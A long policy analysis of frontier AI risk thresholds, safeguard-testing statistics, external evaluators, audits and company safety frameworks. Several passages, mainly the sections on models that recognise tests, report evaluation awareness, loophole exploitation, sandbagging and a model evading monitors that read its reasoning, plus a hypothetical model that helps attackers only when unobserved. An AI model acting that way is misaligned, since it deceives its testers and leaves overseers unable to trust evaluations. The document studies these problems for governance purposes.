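Most developers use capability thresholds because a test score is much easier to obtain than an estimate of risk. A score is only a stand-in for risk, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

The easiest way for a company to avoid failing the test is to leave the threshold vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Most companies used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help is meaningful. OpenAI set a numerical threshold for AI that improves itself, at a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. No company set a measurable limit for its safeguards,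 such as requiring jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) to work less than 1% of the time. Several companies have since rewritten their frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the new versions still sometimes lack numerical thresholds.

A company can also reinterpret a vague threshold once a model reaches it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes an example. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that many models already gave significant help if the wording was taken at face value. It still concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, had not crossed the threshold, because a literal reading did not match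 the risks its policy was about, and said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic may well have been right about the danger, but a threshold cannot reliably stop a release if the company can set aside its literal meaning.

Precise thresholds have loopholes too. Anterola and colleagues propose one for cyberattacks. Their test is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely, and a model that can finish at all would need stronger safeguards. In February 2026, the leading models never finished in ten attempts. In April, GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

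The rule has to set how much computing the model may use in the test. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text that the model reads or writes) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A developer that tested with a low limit could therefore pass even if its model were as capable as one that failed with a higher limit.

Anterola and colleagues also want to stop one lucky attempt from deciding the result, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. One lucky attempt would still decide the result, because with the type of interval they use (Clopper–Pearson), a single success always puts the lower end above zero, however many attempts fail.

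### Limits on how likely harm is

A risk threshold needs two numbers, one for how severe the harm is and one for how likely it is allowed to be. State laws supply only the first. California counts an event as a catastrophe if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. That figure is the same for a model with a 1 in 10 chance of causing such an event this year and a model with a 1 in 10 million chance. The only words in California's definition that could separate the two models are "foreseeable and material", which have no number attached.

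Company frameworks have the same gap. OpenAI called a harm severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies they reviewed, including these two, said what probability of a harm of a given severity it would accept.

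Other industries do give probabilities, but the figures vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million, under British limits on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. A legislature that wanted to copy another industry's number would therefore have to decide which industry to follow.

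The scope of the limit matters as much as the number. If Ellerby applied its limit of 1 in 100,000 to each of 20 pathogens, the total risk could reach 1 in 5,000 without any pathogen exceeding its limit. American regulators avoided this problem when they simplified their rules for rocket launches. They replaced three limits of 30 in a million, each for a different type of accident, with one limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total about the same. The period matters too, because if Ellerby counted only harm within 12 months of release, it would miss harm from an attacker who needed three years to build a weapon.

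A company can also pass by producing a low estimate, since nobody can measure a model's risk directly, as they can its score on a test. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set capability thresholds. Ellerby would model the steps by which someone could turn the chatbot's help into an attack, then work out how capable a model could be before the estimated risk passed 1 in 100,000. If the answer were 50 virus tasks, Ellerby would have to lower its capability threshold from 70 tasks to 50. The estimate would still be uncertain, but Ellerby would have made it before it had a finished model to sell.

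### Comparisons with other models

A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to a baseline. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate than total risk, because testers can give the same tasks to people with and without the model. But a developer can make almost any model pass by choosing a dangerous enough baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several baselines in use: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

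Researchers found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, allowed for comparisons with competitors. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own model better protected than the competitor's, and find that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

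The reasoning is plausible, since strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But a company often cannot tell how capable a competitor's model is or how well its hidden safeguards work. Williams and colleagues add that total risk may rise even if the company judges both correctly. Some harms, such as damage to users' mental health, grow with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. Attackers may also combine two models with different strengths.

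Small increases in risk also add up. If each of 20 releases is 10% riskier than the one before, the last is almost seven times as risky as the original model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model may look safe enough compared with its predecessors while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The problem is worst for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are published. For this reason, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging each open-weight release against the last.

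European transport regulators require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This comparison works when the existing system is safe, but in AI the baseline may be a model that nobody outside its developer has judged acceptable. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

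A fixed baseline would prevent the drift. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so later models cannot make the test easier. But the conditions of 2021 become harder to recreate each year, now that ordinary web searches return AI-written answers. The allowed increase over the baseline should also be an absolute amount, not a percentage. As Koessler and colleagues note, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Some risks have no baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes this point about loss of control, which could not happen in a world without AI.

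### How many clean tests are enough

Once a model is capable of something dangerous, its safety case depends on how often its safeguards fail. Suppose Ellerby's testers send the model n harmful requests and it refuses them all. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. If every request has the same chance of getting through, and the results are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no failures is

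(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>.

If each request fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n requests is (1 − p)^n. When a test finds no failures, Ellerby can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Setting the chance equal to 0.05 gives a limit on p of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, Ellerby therefore needs about 30,000 requests without a failure.

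| Harmful requests, all refused | Highest failure rate that the result leaves open |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

The first row uses the exact formula because 3/n is slightly too high for very small samples. If one request gets through, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and Ellerby needs about 47,000 requests to support the same claim.

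It is easy to read too much into small samples. Anterola and colleagues list a success rate below 5% for models that never finished the network attack in ten attempts, but ten failures can show only that the rate is below about 26%. Large samples are practical when software can easily send 30,000 requests, but nobody could repeat the eight-week laboratory trial with 30,000 novices.

The formula accounts only for sampling error. It assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and both assumptions are doubtful for AI models.

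Testers often produce large numbers of requests by rewording a smaller set. If Ellerby's 30,000 requests are 100 versions each of 300 originals, and the model treats all the versions alike, the company has in effect run 300 trials. It can then claim only that the failure rate is below 1%, a limit 100 times higher than the one it wanted to claim.

Attackers cause more trouble because they look for exceptions. If one phrasing in a million gets past the filters, a test of 30,000 random phrasings has a 97% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly and post it online, and the filters may then fail almost every time someone copies it. Such exceptions are common. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models then in use from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon.

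The way people use a model also changes after release, as customers connect it to new software or ask questions that the testers did not foresee. Ziosi and colleagues report that models tend to be less safe in languages with little training data, so a model that passes a safety test in English may fail the same test in Zulu.

The assumption fails completely if the model recognises the test. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 1% of the cases it takes to be real, and never when it detects a test. If it detects every test, 30 million clean trials would be no more informative than 30,000. Ellerby would need tests that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, or evidence from inside the model.

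### From a harm budget to a failure rate

A regulator could start from the amount of harm it will accept and work backwards to a failure rate. Suppose it allows Ellerby's chatbot to add $1 million a year in expected damage from cyberattacks, meaning the average over many possible years. To turn this budget into a test, Ellerby makes five assumptions:

1. Users send the chatbot 1 billion queries a year.
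2. One query in 10,000 is a real request for help with an attack, which makes 100,000 harmful requests.
3. A failure is a complete, usable answer to a harmful request, and partial answers do no damage.
4. One failure in 100 leads to a successful attack that would not otherwise have happened.
5. Each of these attacks does $1 million in damage on average.

A failure then costs $10,000 on average (1/100 × $1 million), so the budget allows 100 failures a year. Across 100,000 harmful requests, that is a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Ellerby could support the claim that its model meets this rate with about 3,000 trials without a failure, if the trials were independent and representative.

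Ellerby could describe the same 100 failures as 1 in 10 million of all queries, which sounds much safer. A rule that limits the failure rate therefore has to specify which queries count. If the limit were just "one failure in 1,000 queries", Ellerby could count requests for recipes and pass with 1 million failures a year.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If one failure in 10 leads to an attack, the permitted rate falls to 1 in 10,000. If harmful requests are also ten times as common, it falls to 1 in 100,000, and Ellerby needs 300,000 trials without a failure. Ellerby cannot settle either assumption by testing the model. It would have to monitor its users, and the regulator would need good data on crime.

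A shared jailbreak could also push failures past the allowance. If 1% of harmful requests used a jailbreak that worked half the time, it would cause 500 failures a year, five times the allowance.

A limit on average damage also doesn't distinguish rare disasters from frequent smaller losses. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 billion attack has the same expected damage as one ordinary $1 million attack a year. A society might tolerate the ordinary attack but not the chance of disaster, so the regulator would need a separate limit for catastrophes.

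Anterola and colleagues made a similar calculation for cybercrime. They multiplied the number of attempted attacks by the chance of success and the damage per success, with and without AI, and took the difference. They estimated that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in damage if it were open to the public. To bring that below $1 billion, access restrictions would have to cut attackers' effective exposure to the model to about 1.5% of the public level.

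These figures are illustrative, since Anterola and colleagues chose many of the inputs themselves. They put the damage from cybercrime today at $500 billion a year, but it could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also leave out the help AI gives defenders. About 73% of the $68 billion comes from high-volume crime such as phishing and common malware, so a model could do enormous damage in a year without any single incident reaching California's $1 billion threshold.

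### Who should set the number

A developer profits from releasing a model, while other people bear much of the risk. Koessler and colleagues therefore consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds, and the British parliamentary committee also wants government to decide which risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* accepts that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards.

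Governments have been slow to set risk thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to identify thresholds for severe risk. By January 2026 nobody had published a single authoritative set, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). ARI wrote that summer that no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes requiring company frameworks to meet federal standards. It also alleges that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, the American government already judges releases by criteria that developers cannot see, and even a crude published limit would be fairer.

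Opponents of government limits worry that the law will fall behind the technology. Daniel King of FAI praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute and leaving the judgement to licensed verifiers, which makes the tests easier to update. But each verifier still needs some idea of how much risk is too much, and without a common limit, two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

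A more serious objection is that present science cannot support a numerical risk limit. Frontier AI has few past incidents to learn from, and companies know their models while governments know more about attackers. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a limit for biological weapons by dividing an attack into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to avoiding detection, but gave up. Existing AI tests mostly cover planning, and researchers have no agreed tests for whether AI helps people stabilise a pathogen or spread it. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numbers can create a false sense of precision, and that harms such as discrimination are hard to express as risk estimates.

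The objection counts more against measuring risk than against setting a limit. A parliament could decide whether a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths is tolerable before anyone could measure a model's risk reliably, because that decision is mainly about values. Leaving the limit unstated doesn't avoid the question, because any company that releases a model accepts some level of risk.

The government can't yet apply such a limit mechanically. Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, for example, the developer might have to notify the regulator or run deeper tests. To make low estimates harder to engineer, a company could ask separate assessors to estimate each stage of an attack, so that none of them controls the total. Using a limit this way is sensible for a company, but it makes a weak law, because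 a developer cannot fail a limit that only informs its decision.

Capability thresholds set by government would be easier to enforce. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes tiers that reflect expected harm, with the response to each tier fixed in advance. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum for all companies. They think outsiders could already check whether a model meets their cyber threshold, but no authority can yet enforce it. They intend the threshold to trigger stronger safeguards, not to decide releases by itself.

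A legislature could adopt a threshold like theirs for cyberattacks now, if it specified the test conditions and updated the test as models improved. For biological weapons, the evidence does not yet show where to set the threshold. A cautious legislature could still set a low provisional one and let developers argue for a higher one, which would at least give them a reason to fund the missing research.

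## Who checks the evidence

A developer normally runs the first tests of its own model and decides which results to report. Laws and company documents use words such as "assessment", "audit" and "verification" for what outsiders do with that evidence, but these words cover three different tasks. Suppose Ellerby argues that its model is safe enough because the model completes only 62 of 100 virus tasks and specialists failed to break its safeguards in 100 hours.

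- An outsider can repeat the tests, or run similar ones, to see whether the results hold up.
- An outsider can check the procedure, by looking in Ellerby's records for proof that it ran the tests it had promised and that the right executive approved the release.
- An outsider can judge the argument, by asking whether these results would show that the risk is acceptable even if they are all correct.

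A model can pass the first two checks and fail the third. An evaluator might reproduce the score of 62, and an auditor might find every signature in place, but a biologist might point out that a determined attacker has months and would not stop after 100 hours.

Under British offshore regulation, HSE's specialists judge the operator's safety argument, and a separate, independent verifier examines the equipment. Most AI rules give outsiders only testing or procedural checks before release, and leave the developer to judge its own safety argument.

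### External evaluators under the EU Code

Appendix 3.5 of the Code (Samwald et al.) requires a signatory to have independent external evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. A signatory is exempt if its model is at least as safe as a reference model, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. To use the second exemption, it must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

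The think tank interface had recommended a similar rule, with an exemption only after a four-week search. It argued that there were still few evaluators and that a firm requirement would give new ones enough certainty to enter the market. The Code is looser, because it mentions 20 business days only as an example. Ellerby could offer so little money that no suitable evaluator replied, then release its model with a slightly larger safety margin of its own choosing. The AI Office could object that this was not a real search, but probably only after the release.

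An evaluator who does get the job is entitled to a lot of help. Under Appendix 3.4, the company must provide:

- adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- relevant information, such as the model's standing instructions, training data and earlier test results;
- enough time to design, run and analyse the tests, for which at least 20 business days is appropriate in most cases;
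- enough computing power and engineering support, including help to find software bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

This goes well beyond a "black-box" test, in which the evaluator sees only the model's answers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) describes outside assessments as indispensable because they bring independence and a wider variety of methods, and it explores secure ways to give evaluators deeper access. Security is a constraint because each additional person with access to a model's internals could leak them. The Code lets companies take this risk into account, so a reluctant company can also cite security as a reason to give evaluators less access.

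The company also may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. The Commission's own evaluators have a similar protection.

Under Appendix 3.5, evaluators test the model but are not asked to judge whether the company's conclusion is right. They could confirm Ellerby's score of 62 without considering whether a limit of 70 makes sense. The AI Office can consider that question, but may receive the evaluators' reports only after the model is on sale.

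### Scoring evaluators and placing them inside companies

The Code requires evaluators to be "adequately qualified", and the AI Office is developing a system to score their qualifications and independence. The Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators should know the risk they are testing for, have the necessary technical skills, and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts mostly liked the proposal but raised questions and concerns, and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence.

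Financial independence is hard to score. An evaluator that earns 40% of its income from Ellerby may own no shares in the company and have no Ellerby staff on its board, but it can hardly afford to lose the contract.

The scores would apply to evaluators that developers hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop excluded the Scientific Panel and the experts the Commission appoints for its own evaluations, because the AI Act has separate requirements for them.

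The AI Office is also considering "embedded" evaluations, in which outside evaluators work with a company for an extended period and have access similar to an employee's to its internal models, systems, staff and documents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November invites proposals for a workshop in January 2027. The Office has not decided how long evaluators should stay, whether they should see training data and incident records, what they may publish, or when a company may redact or delay their findings. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies.

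An embedded evaluator could find out what a company left out of its safety case. Suppose Ellerby had written 150 virus tasks, then dropped the 50 on which its model did best. An evaluator who received only the remaining 100 would reproduce the score of 62 exactly, but one who had worked alongside the testing team might know about the other 50.

Evaluators who spend a year among Ellerby's staff risk adopting their assumptions. The Nimrod's independent adviser shared an assumption with the people whose work it was checking when it endorsed the aircraft's safety case. The AI Office is asking whether embedded evaluators should rotate and whether they need cooling-off periods.

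### Illinois's yearly audits

From January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. (A company that first qualifies later has 90 days to comply.) Under the text passed by the General Assembly, the auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of the risks from internal use. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section, so the compulsory audit seems to exclude it.

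The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. The report must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough power to do their jobs.

The auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own procedure. If Ellerby had promised to add a filter once its model could complete 40 virus tasks, and then released the model at that level without one, the auditor should report that. If Ellerby had promised a filter only at 70 tasks, the auditor would have to report that the company complied, even if the auditor thought the limit reckless.

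The auditor may have to judge safety if a company makes public claims about it. The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Ellerby announces that its model poses no serious biological risk, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section would have to ask whether the statement misleads the public. Illinois has the same good-faith exception as California, so the auditor need only decide whether Ellerby had reasonable grounds for its claim. A cautious company could avoid the question by making no such claim.

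Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) expects AI audits to involve complex judgements about model safety and whether safeguards work. Good auditors may well make these judgements, but the law does not clearly require them to.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed standards for checking a company's accounts, but there are no comparable standards for frontier AI. The Chicago Tribune's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) argues that the law describes a profession that does not exist. The law does require auditors to have experience employing or contracting with specialists in frontier AI safety, so an accounting firm could not do the work with accountants alone.

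Auditors can see all "materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require them to read the materials on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. It is unclear whether "materials" includes the model itself, which an auditor would need in order to test Ellerby's filter.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. An unfavourable report does not stop a release or automatically lead to a fine, although Cooley warns companies that such reports may become "roadmaps for regulators". Because audits are annual, Ellerby could release a model and replace it before the next audit.

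### Who pays the evaluator

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious corruption, but an auditor who wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that policymakers increasingly rely on evaluators who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will work like financial accounting firms. But accounting firms can have conflicts of interest. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while also earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created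 a public body to oversee the auditors of listed companies.

California has begun to supervise AI auditors through two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that can assess AI systems and models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit".

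Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that both laws define such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, so this too is a check of procedure. Since SB 53 requires no audit, the register will control who may perform audits but won't make frontier developers commission them. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because national and international auditing standards are still developing and could conflict with California's.

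*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, or protect AI companies more than people. In Illinois, for example, Ellerby could show a clean audit to customers, journalists and judges as proof that its model is safe, even though the auditor had checked only whether Ellerby followed its own rules.

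A legislature could weaken the auditor's incentive to please the client by having the state choose the auditor. Developers could still pay for the audits. Levi and colleagues note that the Illinois agency that administers the law may already charge large developers fees to cover its expenses. If the state used a similar fee to hire auditors, Ellerby could not replace an auditor who had criticised it.

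### Government testers without a right of access

The American and British government testing bodies, CAISI and AISI, rely on developers for access to models, though not for income. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test major new models before and after release. The federal review of June 2026 is also voluntary, and AISI has no statutory right of access.

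A developer can therefore refuse to hand over a model, or release it before the testers have finished, without breaking any access law.

Both bodies mainly run tests. They can tell a developer that its safeguards are weak, but they do not formally accept or reject its safety case. Their tests can still reveal dangers that a commercial evaluator would miss, because governments know more about attackers.

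CAISI and AISI are also trying to agree on methods through a network of ten government members, including the EU, Japan and Kenya. The network completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its members also discussed the difficulties of evaluating AI agents, which are harder to test than a chatbot that answers a single question because they act over many steps.

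| Rule or proposal | Outsider | Main task | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Evaluators hired by the developer | Run tests | Before release |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission or its experts | Run tests and judge the risk | Usually after release |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Auditor hired by the developer | Check the procedure | Every year |
| Voluntary government testing | CAISI or AISI | Run tests | Before release, if the developer agrees |
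| FRONTIER Act, July version | Compliance auditor for large developers | Check the procedure | Not tied to each release |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed verifier for very large developers | Judge whether safety practices are good enough | Not tied to each release |
| Anthropic's June framework | Independent evaluator | Judge the developer's risk report | At least every six months |

Of the rules in the table that are already law, only the AI Act gives an outsider the power to reject the developer's argument.

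### Evidence that reviewers cannot compare

Even a reviewer with the power to judge a safety case may find it hard to tell a strong one from a weak one. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* (October 2026) concludes that developers' evaluations of biological risk are difficult to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

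If companies use different baselines, their results can mislead a regulator who compares them. Suppose 10% of novices finish a laboratory task with the internet alone, 15% with a competitor's model and 18% with Ellerby's. Ellerby could accurately report that its model raises the success rate by 80% compared with the internet, or by 20% compared with the competitor's model. If Ellerby chose the second figure and a more careful company chose the internet as its baseline, a regulator who read only the headline figures might worry more about the careful company.

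GovAI recommends that developers report such gains in a standard format, specify in advance which response follows when a model reaches each capability threshold, and report how well their safeguards resist misuse. Martino Lena would only require developers to disclose choices like these, whereas a standard format would also limit the choices. Some of GovAI's nine recommendations depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

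GovAI also found that evaluations focus on a model's ordinary public version. They less consistently cover versions for trusted users, which may have looser safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 is one such version. An evaluator who tested only the public version, Fable 5.1, would learn little about whether Anthropic vets Mythos users well enough.

### Too little time for the best tests

The Code suggests giving evaluators 20 business days, or about four weeks. The laboratory trial with 153 novices lasted eight weeks, not counting the time needed to recruit people and analyse the results. In four weeks, an evaluator could rerun Ellerby's 100 virus tasks many times but could not repeat a trial like this, which is the kind of study that best shows whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory. The 30-day limit on the American review causes the same problem.

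Short deadlines push outside evaluators towards automated tests, which are quick to repeat but least like a real attack. Evaluators could start a long trial on an early version of the model while the company finishes training, but the company would then have to show that the final version is no more capable than the one tested. An evaluator embedded in the company would have more time for the trial and would know what had changed since it began.

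### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, reported increased signs of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Test results can mislead even if a model recognises only some of its tests. Suppose Ellerby's model gives dangerous help for 1 in 1,000 harmful requests in real use, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, the tests will show a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the real rate. Ellerby could correct for this if it knew the 90% figure, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

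Repeating the test would not reveal the error, because an outside evaluator with similar questions would also measure about 1 in 10,000. A procedural audit would not reveal it either, since Ellerby ran every test it had promised. Someone has to question whether the model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use. A rule that assigns outsiders only to repeat tests and audit procedures leaves that question to the developer.

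The Code addresses part of the problem. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluations to use state-of-the-art methods to minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly. It suggests methods such as extra training, which can reveal abilities that a model has hidden. This helps establish what a model can do, but it is less useful for predicting how the original model will behave when nobody is testing it.

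Evaluators with access to the model's reasoning and internal activity could look for signs that it has recognised a test. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against some monitors is a reason not to rely on its written reasoning alone. Evaluators could also compare the model's behaviour in tests with records of its behaviour in real work. The AI Office is considering whether embedded evaluators should see logs of a company's internal use, which would allow this comparison before release. However, the logs would contain few real attacks, so evaluators would learn more from them about a model that misbehaves on its own than about one that helps criminals.

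### Carnegie's recommendations

In their Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues call for more capacity to evaluate AI. They also recommend that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

Better incident reports would let the state check developers' tests without more testing. If Ellerby's evaluators found almost no failures but police reported several attacks planned with its chatbot, the state would have good reason to doubt the tests. This check comes too late for the first victims, and it cannot replace an assessment before release when a single failure could be catastrophic.

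The state would also need independent people to interpret the evidence, but experts move easily between companies, governments and the organisations that advise them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, and another to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' confidential summaries under SB 53. A member of the report's advisory group now works at OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone's judgement was biased. Long cooling-off periods would make evaluators more independent, but would also exclude some of the few people who know how to do the work.

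## What developers have submitted and whether it has stopped a release

The leading AI developers already write documents that resemble safety cases, and their own executives decide whether to accept them. There appears to be no public example of a developer or government keeping a frontier model off the market because its safety case failed. In 2026 Anthropic and the American government delayed or withdrew a few models, but they gave other reasons.

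### Who accepts the argument inside each company

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic explains how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, what they can do, which safeguards it uses, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk. When it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

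Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must approve the report if the decision relies heavily on the marginal risk argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

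The policy sets no maximum level of risk. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe could pass if the two executives thought its medical benefits were worth the risk.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, divides the safety argument between a report on what a model can do and a report on its safeguards. Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" in its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a "critical capability level", its name for a dangerous level of ability.

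| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| Can the board intervene? | It must approve if marginal risk is important | It can reverse the decision | Not specified |
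| Does the framework cover internal use? | Yes, for models with significantly higher risks | Yes, at the highest capability level | Yes, for large-scale use of some models that could speed up AI research |

All three companies take their competitors' behavior into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a less careful rival releases an equally dangerous model. Google DeepMind warned in 2025 that some of its measures would protect society only if other companies adopted them too.

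Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match the model, but lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, but cannot do at least as well itself. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it has helped to double the pace of AI progress.

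If Anthropic had such a model and a weak argument for its safety, and one careless competitor were a month behind, neither promise would apply and the policy would let Anthropic go ahead. The company says it would strongly consider pausing anyway, but it has not committed to pausing in the kind of race where people would most want that commitment.

### Why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that an executive explained the change by saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

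Anthropic wrote that the total risk depends on every developer. It argued that if a careful company stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument is stronger against an open-ended pause than against a delay of a few weeks, which a leading company could probably survive.

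The reasoning also supports having someone other than the developer decide whether to accept a safety case. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are adequate. A regulator with that power could hold every company to the same standard, so meeting it would not put any company at a competitive disadvantage.

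The rewrite also weakened a duty to make a safety case. Under the old policy, once a model passed a threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) and explained how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not passed the threshold, but that passing it was becoming difficult to rule out and the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy turned the requirement into a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to report on the risk, and expects but does not guarantee that it will meet the recommendation.

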